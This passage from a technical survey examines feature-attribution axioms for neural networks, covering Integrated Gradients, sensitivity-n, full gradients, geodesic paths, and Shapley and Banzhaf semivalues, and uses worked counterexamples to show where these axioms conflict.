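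$$\operatorname{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, and the star means that the gradient counts only the direct effect, not routes through other components. Unlike the connections in Anthropic's frozen graphs, these can pass through real nonlinearities, and the gradient describes them only near the current input. The problem of flat regions therefore returns. Suppose that an attention head chooses between two words, and one word's score is 10 higher than the other's. That word's attention weight is 0.99995, and the slope times the lead is about 0.0005. Removing the lead would lower the weight to 0.5. IG from a zero baseline would recover that difference of about 0.5, but it requires more computation and a baseline that somebody has to justify.

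## Stronger forms of completeness: subsets, local dependence and no cancellation

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, IG gives $(1/2,1/2)$, which adds up to 1, but so does $(100.5,-99.5)$, the result of integrating along a path that circles the unit square 100 times. Researchers have tried to strengthen completeness by constraining the sums for smaller groups of features, by requiring the scores to reflect the network's behavior near the input, and by forbidding scores that cancel each other. Each of these conditions conflicts with completeness or with the axioms that usually accompany it.

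### Removing any n features

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a property called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i\in S}A_i=f(x)-f(x'_S;\,x_{N\setminus S}).$$

The right-hand side is the change in output when the features in $S$ return to their baseline values and the rest stay fixed. If $n$ is the total number of features, the condition is completeness.

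For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 1. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, so no attribution can satisfy both axioms.

Sensitivity-1 already determines every score, so whether the equations for larger groups also hold depends only on the model, not on the attribution method. They hold for every $n$ exactly when the effect of removing a group is always the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. Ancona and colleagues state the condition as linearity of the model, which is stricter than necessary, since IG's scores of $(1,1)$ for $x_1^2+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ satisfy every equation.

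Their proof also wrongly assumes that any failure must show up by $n=2$. Suppose that any one of three symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, so $f=1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$, and the patient has all three. Removing one or two symptoms changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 both hold if every score is zero. Removing all three changes the output by 1, so sensitivity-3 fails.

### From requirement to measurement

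Since almost no model allows a method to satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes. For each input and $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset, for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features. They compared IG with three other gradient-based methods and with occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and so satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction.

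The correlation for occlusion fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment. The paper recommends occlusion for finding the few most important features, and methods such as IG for measuring the combined effect of many features. For a shallow network that rates film reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlation at nearly every $n$, which suggests that the network roughly adds up the effects of individual words. On the large image classifier Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change in the output.

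One of their examples shows why the size of the group matters. In a picture of a handwritten zero, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle and occlusion did not. When they removed the top-scoring pixels one by one, removing occlusion's pixels changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing IG's changed it more. Removing a single blank pixel hardly affects the network's output, but removing a whole patch does. They had scaled the images so that the background was $-1$ and a pen stroke was 1, so setting a blank pixel to 0 turned it grey, and removing the patch filled in the hole of the handwritten zero.

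The measurement is also more lenient than the property, because doubling every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A method can therefore reach a perfect correlation without getting a single sum right. One could instead measure the squared errors in the equations. Sarpong and Commey list as a known result that Shapley values are equivalent to a weighted linear regression, and the errors in that regression are exactly the errors in these equations. So the Shapley value already minimizes these squared errors across all the subsets, for one particular weighting of the subsets and with the total held exact.

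### Scores that depend only on the linear piece

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function $w_k\cdot x+b_k$ in each region $k$. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proposed that the scores within a region should depend only on $w_k$ and $b_k$, a property they call weak dependence. The gradient satisfies it because it equals $w_k$ everywhere in region $k$.

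IG does not. The paper's example is a function with slopes $(1,3)$ where both features are at most 1 and slopes $(3,1)$ where both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, IG gives $(2.5,3.5)$ at the input $(1.5,1.5)$, $(4,4)$ at $(2,2)$ and $(10,6)$ at $(4,4)$. All three inputs are in the same region, but the ranking of the features reverses. No ReLU network computes this function, because it jumps to zero when only one feature is above 1. The continuous function $x_1+3x_2+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ has the same problem, with scores of $(3.5,4.5)$, $(6,6)$ and $(16,12)$ at the same inputs.

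Srinivas and Fleuret find the reversal counterintuitive. A defender of IG can answer that most of the rise from zero to $(1.5,1.5)$ happens where $x_2$ has the steeper slope, so $x_2$ deserves more of the credit. The two sides want different information. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose combined value in ten years is $1.05x_1+10x_2$, where someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The investor can use the slopes, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar, and the contributions, 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, to see where the final capital comes from.

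Weak dependence conflicts with completeness when completeness is defined as a sum. For $f(x)=x$ with a baseline of 0, weak dependence requires the same score at $x=1$ and $x=2$, but completeness requires scores of 1 and 2.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove something stronger, because they use a broader notion of completeness. They call a method complete if some fixed formula recovers $f(x)-f(x')$ from the two points and the scores at both of them. The slope of $f(x)=x$ passes this test, since we can multiply it by $x-x'$. The proof, first without a baseline, goes as follows:

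1. With $D$ features, a linear piece has $D$ weights and one bias, which makes $D+1$ numbers.
2. Weak dependence makes the $D$ scores a function of those $D+1$ numbers, so two different pieces must share the same scores.
3. The fixed formula then returns the same output for both pieces at every input in the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which contradicts step 2.

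The same argument applies to methods that also use the function's slope in the baseline's region. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ both have slope 0 at the baseline $-1$ and slope 1 at the input 2, but between those points the first rises by 2 and the second by 1. A formula that uses only the slopes and the two points gives the same result for both functions, so it cannot match both increases.

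Step 2 implicitly assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and the bias. Without this assumption, a method could in principle encode two numbers in a single score by interleaving their digits, though such a method would be undesirable. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, and Srinivas and Fleuret regard both as special cases.

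### Scoring the biases

Their remedy is to give the biases scores too. For a ReLU network with biases $b_1,\dots,b_F$,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_{j=1}^{F}b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

If there are no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the first sum alone equals the output. Treating each bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1 adds the second sum. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at $x=2$, the input contributes 2 and the bias contributes $-1$, for a total of 1. The paper calls the combined list of slopes and bias terms the full gradient. It recovers the output exactly, and it satisfies weak dependence because the slopes and bias terms stay constant within a region.

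The full gradient also needs no baseline. But for $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, the function on which the plain gradient failed, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant in front and nothing to $x$. In a similar case, a doctor who asks which measurement raised a patient's risk score would learn only that the network contains a constant.

The bias scores also violate implementation invariance. The function $f(x)=x$ equals both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-5)-5$. At $x=1$, the first network has no bias scores, while the second has scores of 5 and $-5$.

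Showing the result as a picture again requires a single number per pixel. The FullGrad method takes absolute values of the bias terms in the convolutional layers, rescales them and adds them into one map. This map is a list of $D$ scores, so the impossibility proof applies to it, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

FullGrad did better than its competitors in both main tests. Blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed the output of an ImageNet classifier least, and removing the pixels it ranked highest and retraining lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier most. However, it did poorly at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the signs matter. A version without the absolute values did much better on that task but worse on the main tests. The FullGrad paper advises practitioners to choose the version that suits their evaluation, which makes it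 hard to treat success on any one test as evidence that the scores are right.

### No cancellation

Large scores of opposite sign can add up to a small change in output. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, blame such scores on straight paths that run through regions where the model is steep. Their axiom, no-cancellation completeness, requires

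$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i|=|f(x)-f(x')|.$$

If a method satisfies ordinary completeness, the new axiom means that no two scores have opposite signs. The new axiom does not imply ordinary completeness. When the output rises by 1, scores of $(-1,0)$ satisfy the new axiom but violate completeness, because they sum to $-1$.

When $f$ is non-decreasing from baseline to input, every average of monotone path methods already satisfies the axiom, since none of the scores is negative. The axiom adds a constraint only when features push the output in opposite directions, and then it can conflict with the combination of completeness, dummy and linearity. Let $f=x_1-x_2$ be a firm's profit, where $x_1$ is revenue and $x_2$ is cost, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The profit is 0 at both points, so no-cancellation completeness requires scores of $(0,0)$. But completeness and dummy give $(1,0)$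 for the function $x_1$ and $(0,-1)$ for the function $-x_2$, and linearity then gives $(1,-1)$ for the profit. The scores $(1,-1)$ are surely right, since the firm's costs cancelled its revenue.

The conflict also arises when the total is nonzero. For $2x_1-x_2$ at the same input, the standard axioms give $(2,-1)$, whose absolute values sum to 3, while the output changes by 1. Dropping linearity and adapting the path to the model doesn't remove the conflict either. The slopes of $x_1-x_2$ are constant, so every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, monotone or not, gives $(1,-1)$.

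### The theorem on shortest paths

Salek and Enguehard nevertheless claim that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic, which here means a shortest path under a distance derived from the model. They define the distance by the matrix $G_x=\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}$. Under this matrix, the length of a small step $dx$ is $|\nabla f\cdot dx|$, which is the amount by which the step changes the output. The length of a whole path is therefore

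$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\bigl|\nabla f(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\bigr|\,dt,$$

the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it. This can't be less than $|f(x)-f(x')|$, and it equals that minimum on every path along which the output never reverses.

The profit example is a counterexample to the theorem. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output stays at 0, so the line has length 0 and no path is shorter. But the line gives scores of $(1,-1)$, which cancel. The error in the proof is the claim that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. This line runs in the direction $(1,1)$, which is perpendicular to the gradient $(1,-1)$.

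If we instead define a geodesic as a path that follows the gradient, there is usually no geodesic between two given points. For example, the gradient of $x_1-x_2$ is $(1,-1)$, and a path that follows it from $(0,0)$ never reaches $(1,1)$. Salek and Enguehard also suggest adding a small multiple of ordinary distance to their own distance. For $x_1-x_2$, this change makes the straight line the only shortest path, but its scores are still $(1,-1)$.

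The converse also fails. For $f(x)=x$ with baseline 0 and input 1, a path can go up to 2 and come back to 1. The score is 1, as the axiom requires, but the path has length 3, while the direct path has length 1.

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the distance hardly narrows the choice of path. Every monotone path is a shortest path, including the one that gives $(0,1)$ and the one that gives $(1,0)$. Some detours are also shortest paths, such as the path from $(0,0)$ to $(0,2)$, then to $(1/2,2)$, and then along the curve $x_1x_2=1$ to $(1,1)$. The output never falls along this path, but the scores are about $(1.69,-0.69)$. The paper acknowledges that shortest paths are not unique where the model is flat. They are not unique in steep regions either, because moving along a contour of the function adds no length.

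### The experiments

In practice, Geodesic Integrated Gradients does not compute these shortest paths exactly. For small models, Salek and Enguehard sample points, connect each to its nearest neighbours, and find the route from baseline to input with the smallest total weighted length. The weighted length of a connection is its ordinary length times the size of the gradient, so moving along a contour no longer counts as zero. For images, they start from the straight line and optimize a path that stays near it but avoids steep regions. Avoiding steep regions may still be useful even though the theorem fails.

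They tested it on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons and on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, with a ConvNeXt classifier and a black baseline.

| Method | Half-moons, purity | Photographs, drop in probability | Photographs, log-odds | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic, nearest neighbours | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic, optimized path | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |
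| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | about 30 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |

The purity test ranks all points by the sum of their absolute scores and counts how many of the top half the model assigns to the upper moon. The table gives the area under the purity curve as the noise in the data grows, and the maximum area is 0.60. The test is a weak measure of how a method divides credit among the features. If a method satisfies no-cancellation completeness, the sum of its absolute scores equals the change in the model's output, so the ranking follows the output. A method that attributed the whole change to the first feature at every point would come close to the maximum.

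The results on photographs are more informative. Both columns summarize the effect of masking between 1% and 65% of the pixels, starting with the highest scores, and higher values are better. The optimized path beats IG by 0.06 on the first measure, where IG beats random scores by 0.05. That is a sizeable gain, but it comes from 100 images and one network, without confidence intervals, and masking has the familiar problem that the network was not trained on such images. The method also takes 14 minutes per photograph, about 840 times as long as IG.

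### Paths that depend on the model

Salek and Enguehard write that their method preserves all the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. It keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, provided the path runs from baseline to input and the function alone determines it. In practice, the optimized path can drift away from its endpoints, so they add a penalty to keep it in place.

The method loses linearity because its path depends on the model. Since the path need not be monotone, the method is also not guaranteed to satisfy sensitivity(a) or non-decreasing positivity. It satisfies symmetry only if it breaks ties between equally short paths in the right way. For $x_1x_2$, the path that raises $x_1$ first is as short as the diagonal but gives the two features unequal scores.

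*Guided Integrated Gradients* had already tried to reduce cancellation, and its version is easier to defend. It aims to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\right|dt,$$

the total size of all the contributions along the path. For $x_1-x_2$ the smallest possible value is 2, and the method accepts that where an axiom would have required 0. Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so the method proceeds greedily. At each step it takes the features with the smallest slopes, such as the lowest 10%, and moves only those towards their input values. Every feature moves in one direction only, so the path is monotone and sensitivity(a) holds. Analysts can also force the path to meet the straight line at chosen points, which keeps it away from strange inputs but brings the scores closer to IG's.

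Because the guided method is not linear, adding a term that involves only one feature can change how the method divides the credit for a separate term. For $x_1x_2+2x_1$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the slopes at the start are 2 and 0, so the guided path raises $x_2$ first and the scores are $(3,0)$. For $x_1x_2+2x_2$, it raises $x_1$ first and the scores are $(0,3)$. The added terms account for $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, which leaves all the credit for the product $x_1x_2$ with $x_1$ in the first function and with $x_2$ in the second.

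A curved path can avoid this side effect if its shape doesn't depend on the model being explained. Salek and Enguehard describe two such methods. Enhanced Integrated Gradients follows a route through neighbouring data points, and Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the path among realistic images. Both use the same path for every model trained on the same data, so linearity holds among those models. Manifold Integrated Gradients requires training the generative model and then retraining the classifier on its reconstructions, so it no longer explains the original classifier. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a graph of how the features cause one another, which the analyst has to supply. It also keeps linearity, because the factors it adds depend on the graph and the causal mechanisms, not on the model.

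## Giving up completeness: other weightings and attribution built from simple functions

Every way of strengthening completeness had problems, so perhaps even plain completeness is too strong a requirement. Kwon and Zou (2022) argue this in *WeightedSHAP*. If we multiply every Shapley value by 10, the scores no longer sum to the change in output, but the features keep their order. Someone who only wants to know which features matter most therefore doesn't need the scores to have a particular sum.

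This shows that completeness doesn't help to rank features, but not that it does harm. According to Kwon and Zou, it can make the ranking worse because it also determines how much weight the Shapley value gives to each group that a feature might join, and other weights may rank the features better.

### Semivalues

In 1981 game theorists worked out what remains of Shapley's theorem without efficiency. The answer is a family of methods called semivalues. To compute one, draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1 from some probability distribution $\mu$, let every other feature be present with probability $t$, independently of the rest, and average what feature $i$ adds:

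$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad p_s=\int_0^1t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,d\mu(t).$$

The other axioms have to be a little stronger than before. The dummy axiom must also require that a feature which adds the same amount $c$ to every group scores $c$. This excludes Kwon and Zou's example of 10 times the Shapley value, which would give such a feature $10c$. A monotonicity axiom rules out negative weights, and a consistency axiom relates the weights for different numbers of features.

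Efficiency then leaves only the uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value. In the unanimity game on a set $T$ of $k$ players, a member of $T$ adds 1 exactly when the other $k-1$ members are present, which happens with probability $\int t^{k-1}d\mu$. The $k$ members' scores must sum to 1, so this integral must equal $1/k$ for every $k$, and only the uniform distribution has these moments.

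The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which always uses $t=1/2$. All $2^{n-1}$ groups that the feature could join then get the same weight:

$$\beta_i(v)=\frac1{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value instead gives each group size the same total weight. With 101 features the difference is large, because most groups contain about half the features. The Banzhaf value puts over 95% of its weight on groups of 40 to 60 features, compared with about 21% for the Shapley value.

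*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-feature game that we can read as an alarm. The alarm sounds if sensor 2 or sensor 3 fires, unless all three sensors fire, which counts as a fault. With 0/1 features this is $f=x_2+x_3-x_2x_3-x_1x_2x_3$. The input to be explained has all three sensors firing, the baseline is all zeros, and the output is 0 for both.

Sensor 2 adds 1 to the empty group, 1 to sensor 1, 0 to sensor 3, and $-1$ to sensors 1 and 3 together. The Banzhaf value is the plain average, $1/4$. The Shapley value weights the four cases by $1/3$, $1/6$, $1/6$ and $1/3$, which gives $1/6$. Sensor 1 only ever adds anything to the pair of sensors 2 and 3, where it adds $-1$, so it gets $-1/4$ and $-1/3$. The two extreme semivalues, which compare a feature with nothing or with everything else, give quite different answers:

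| Semivalue | Chance that each other feature is present | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | $-1/4$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley | uniform between 0 and 1 | $-1/3$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Leave one out | 1 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ |

Leave-one-out is the same thing as occlusion, and only the Shapley row sums to the change in output.

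*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses a formula that connects this family to IG. Let $\bar v(z)$ be the expected output when each feature $j$ is present with probability $z_j$. For the alarm, $\bar v$ is the formula for $f$ with probabilities in place of the 0/1 values, so its slope in the first feature is $-z_2z_3$. At the midpoint $(1/2,1/2,1/2)$ that slope is $-1/4$, the Banzhaf value. Its average along the diagonal from all zeros to all ones is $-1/3$, the Shapley value. The Shapley value is therefore IG applied to $\bar v$. The Banzhaf value is a gradient at one point, so Banzhaf values, like plain gradients, need not add up to the total.

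### Does it change the ranking?

With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values differ by the same amount for every feature, $1/12$ of the coefficient on $x_1x_2x_3$, so their signed order is always the same. Their order by absolute size can differ, as in the alarm, where sensor 1 comes first under Shapley but ties with the others under Banzhaf.

Shapley and Banzhaf values can order features differently by signed score with as few as four features. For $x_1x_2x_3+0.3x_4$ with all features at 1, both methods give $x_4$ a score of 0.3. Each of the other three features gets $1/3$ from Shapley and $1/4$ from Banzhaf, so $x_4$ ranks last under Shapley and first under Banzhaf. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), the two rankings are often similar in practice.

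The Banzhaf value satisfies an axiom called 2-efficiency. If we merge two features into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, its score must be the sum of the two old scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) states that only the Banzhaf value satisfies this axiom among methods of this kind. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(2,1)$, its scores are $(17,10)$, the same as Shapley's. If we split the first feature into two columns, the Banzhaf value gives them 8.5 each and keeps their total at 17, whereas the Shapley total rises to 18. But the score of the unchanged second feature falls from 10 to 8.5, further than under Shapley.

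*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argued early on for using the Banzhaf value on decision trees, partly because it can be computed with less rounding error. That reason is now somewhat weaker, because Li and colleagues replaced a fast algorithm for Shapley values on trees with an equally fast one and found that the old algorithm's accumulated errors were up to $10^{15}$ times larger.

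### Learning the weights

Kwon and Zou test rankings by how quickly the top features recover the model's output. They rank the features by absolute score, reveal them one at a time, and after each one compute the expected output given the values revealed so far. They then sum the gaps between these expectations and the true output, where a lower sum is better.

Let $f=1.5x_1+x_2$, where the features are standard normal with correlation 0.6. At the input $(1,-2)$, the output is $-0.5$. Someone who knows only $x_1$ expects 2.1, and someone who knows only $x_2$ expects $-3.8$. The first guess is closer to the output, so $x_1$ should rank first. But the conditional Shapley values are 2.7 and $-3.2$, which rank $x_2$ first by magnitude.

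Kwon and Zou call the Shapley value suboptimal because of such cases, which they find more often as the correlation grows. But the Shapley value isn't obviously wrong here. In this model it disagrees with the measure only when the two features have opposite signs, so that each is misleading on its own. At $(1,-2)$, the supposedly more influential feature suggests a clearly positive output, but the true output is negative.

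With two features, leave-one-out is guaranteed to perform best, because its score for $x_1$ equals the error that remains when one knows only $x_2$. It also outperformed the Shapley value in a simulation with 100 correlated features. However, its estimates had the largest relative errors of any group size, so Kwon and Zou prefer a weighted mean over several sizes.

WeightedSHAP tries about a dozen weightings and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. Most of the candidates are Beta Shapley values, which draw $t$ from a beta distribution and so give more weight to small or large groups. In the simulation with correlation 0.6, the average recovery error was 1.65 for Shapley, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP.

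Part of this gain is automatic, as Kwon and Zou acknowledge, because the Shapley weights are among the candidates and WeightedSHAP therefore cannot do worse on the measure it optimizes. Comparisons with the true outcomes are better evidence, since those outcomes aren't used to pick the weights. WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features on an airfoil dataset, and an AUC (a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 at best) of 0.995 with 14 features on a credit card fraud dataset. The Shapley ranking never matched either result. However, Kwon and Zou had tripled the number of features in the real datasets by adding artificial ones that correlate with the originals but have no direct link to the outcome. This favours a method that is good at skipping redundant features. Predicting well from few features is also a different goal from explaining what the model did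 with all of them.

WeightedSHAP gives up linearity as well as efficiency. Any fixed weighting produces scores that are linear in the model, but WeightedSHAP chooses the weighting separately for each model and input, so the scores for two models need not add up to the scores for their sum.

### Efficiency or linearity?

In the more recent *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues trained decision trees on nine datasets and compared nine Beta Shapley values, including the ordinary Shapley value, with the Banzhaf value on 200 inputs per tree. They measured insertion, which adds features from the top of the ranking and should raise the output quickly. They also measured deletion, which keeps only features from the bottom and should leave the output low. The Beta Shapley value that did best on one measure often did not do best on the other. Kwon and Zou had likewise written that no single method does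 best at both adding and removing features.

Li and colleagues conclude that linearity is the problem. A model with $N$ features defines $2^N$ outputs, one for each combination of present features, and a linear method compresses them into $N$ scores in the same way for every model. They support this with a version of the theorem that such methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions.

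Li and colleagues therefore drop linearity in their own method. It starts at the midpoint of $\bar v$, where the gradient is the Banzhaf value, and climbs towards a set of features that makes the output high while the remaining features make it low. The final scores are the average of the gradients along the way, and they still satisfy dummy, monotonicity and equal treatment of interchangeable features. The method clearly beat every semivalue on insertion and stayed competitive on deletion, even against a baseline that used the best Beta Shapley value for each input. But the climb optimizes a target that Li and colleagues derived from insertion and deletion, so the result shows that a method can be optimized for these tests, not that its scores explain the model better.

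### Does completeness force gradient times input?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) attack completeness from another side in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They claim that completeness, dummy and linearity together leave so little freedom that every method ends up close to gradient times input, the simple method that IG was supposed to improve on. Their argument, for inputs and baselines in the unit cube, goes as follows:

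1. If $f$ depends on one feature only, dummy gives zero to the others and completeness gives that feature the whole difference $f(x)-f(x')$.
2. By linearity, a linear function with coefficients $w_j$ must have the scores $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$.
3. A smooth function equals its linear approximation at some point $x_0$ plus a remainder. If its curvature never exceeds $M$ (the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives), the remainder is at most $dM/2$, where $d$ is the number of features.
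4. Assume that changing a model's output by at most $\delta$ anywhere changes the list of scores by at most $L\delta$. The scores of the remainder are then at most $LdM/2$.

Together these steps give

$$\bigl\|A(x,x',f)-\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')\bigr\|_2\le\frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. With $x_0=x$ and a zero baseline, the second term on the left is gradient times input.

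The inequality is correct but uninformative unless the function is nearly linear. For $x_1^2x_2$ on the unit square, $M$ is about 3.24, and $L=2$ for the baseline Shapley value, so the bound is about 6.5, while the entire output to be divided is 1. Gradient times input gives $(2,1)$ and the Shapley value gives $(1/2,1/2)$, a difference that the bound allows.

The bound also holds for every $x_0$ in the cube. When it is small, gradients taken anywhere in the cube give almost the same scores, which means that $f$ is almost linear, and everyone already agrees on the scores of a linear function.

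Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks. But as the smoothing shrinks, the slope at each kink changes over a shorter distance, so $M$ grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. The methods can be far apart on such networks, as in the earlier example of the flat stretch of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where gradient times input gives 0 and completeness requires 1.

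### Continuity with respect to the model

Step 4 assumes that two models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores. This is continuity in the model, which differs from continuity in the input. It looks like a natural extension of implementation invariance, which covers only models with exactly equal outputs.

The baseline Shapley value satisfies it, because each score is an average of differences between outputs. IG does not. Take

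$$f(x_1,x_2)=\varepsilon\sin\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. On the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1=x_2$, so the slope in $x_1$ is $1/\varepsilon$ all the way and the scores are $(1/\varepsilon,-1/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the function stays within 0.01 of zero everywhere, and IG gives scores of 100 and $-100$.

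The theorem therefore does not cover IG, the method its three axioms came from. IG satisfies a similar bound for a different reason. The curvature limits how fast the slope can change, so IG's distance from gradient times input is at most $M\sqrt d/2$. This bound is also informative only for nearly linear functions.

The example is a stronger objection to IG than the theorem is. Adding this ripple to a model would change no decision unless the output was within 0.01 of a threshold, yet the ripple would add far more to the attributions than anything else in the model. One possible defense is that IG measures slopes, so two models count as close only if both their outputs and their slopes are close. IG is continuous in that sense. As with symmetric monotonicity, whether this defense is good depends on whether the slopes between baseline and input mean anything.

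### Three contradictions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that the axioms are brittle, because small and natural-looking changes make them inconsistent. They give three proofs.

The first drops the baseline and requires the scores to sum to $f(x)$. If $f$ is a constant such as 5, it depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom requires every score to be zero, and the scores cannot sum to 5.

The second makes the dummy axiom local. If $f$ does not depend on a feature anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of the input, that feature must get zero. Let $f$ be 1 when $x_1\ge0$ and 0 otherwise, with both features negative in the baseline. At an input whose first feature is greater than $\delta$, the function is constant within $\delta$ of the input, so both scores must be zero. But the output has risen from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 1.

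The third strengthens symmetry, so that interchangeable features get equal scores even when their values differ. Suppose $f$ counts how many of two features are at least 0, both features are negative at the baseline, and the input is $(1,-1)$. Dummy, completeness and linearity give $(1,0)$, because only the first feature has crossed zero, but strong symmetry and completeness give $(1/2,1/2)$.

The first and third proofs are stronger evidence against the modified axioms than against completeness. A constant has nothing to divide among the features, and strong symmetry would give equal credit to someone who paid 3 euros into a fund and someone who paid 1. The second proof is another case of the conflict that Srinivas and Fleuret found between completeness and scores that depend only on the model's behavior near the input.

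### Scores for boxes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only two axioms, linearity and continuity in the model. In place of the others, they start from indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. These functions are so simple that people might agree on their scores.

In two dimensions, take the box $a<x_1\le b$, $c<x_2\le d$. The first feature gets the score $d-c$ if its value lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. The second gets $b-a$ if its value lies between $c$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise. Each nonzero score is the length of the other feature's interval, because a long interval is easy to satisfy. If the box allows almost any value of $x_2$, then being inside it depends mainly on $x_1$.

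Any continuous function is approximately a sum of many small boxes, each multiplied by the function's value there. Linearity adds up their scores, and continuity carries the result over to the function itself as the boxes shrink. On the unit square the outcome is

$$A_1=\int_0^1f(x_1,y)\,dy,\qquad A_2=\int_0^1f(y,x_2)\,dy.$$

Each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. Plotting this score against the feature's value gives the partial dependence plot, an older tool for showing how a model's average output changes with one feature. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores are $1/2$ and $1/3$. A decision tree is exactly a finite sum of boxes, so linearity gives its scores without taking a limit.

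Other choices for the boxes lead to other methods. A representation theorem from functional analysis says that every linear and continuous attribution has the form

$$A_j(x,f)=\int f(y)\,d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where $\mu_{j,x}$ is a measure that spreads positive or negative weight over the input space. To choose a method is to choose these measures. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover the expected output given the value of one feature, the average output when the other features vary independently or as they do in the data, and the coefficients of a linear model.

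The particular scores they start from are hard to accept because they give credit to features that have no effect on the output. For the box $0.4<x_1\le0.6$, $0<x_2\le1$ and the input $(0.5,0.5)$, the second feature makes no difference to the output but gets a score of 0.2. For $f=x_1$, the second feature always gets $1/2$, the average output. Subtracting the average output from every score restores the dummy axiom, and the framework permits this because the weights may be negative. The result is again a semivalue, the one that compares each feature alone with no features at all.

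Completeness is also compatible with the framework. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the first feature's Shapley value is $\tfrac12f(1,1)+\tfrac12f(1,0)-\tfrac12f(0,1)-\tfrac12f(0,0)$, which is an integral with weights at the four corners. The framework does exclude IG, because no fixed finite weights could turn outputs of at most 0.01 into scores of 100 and then 1,000 as the ripple shrinks.

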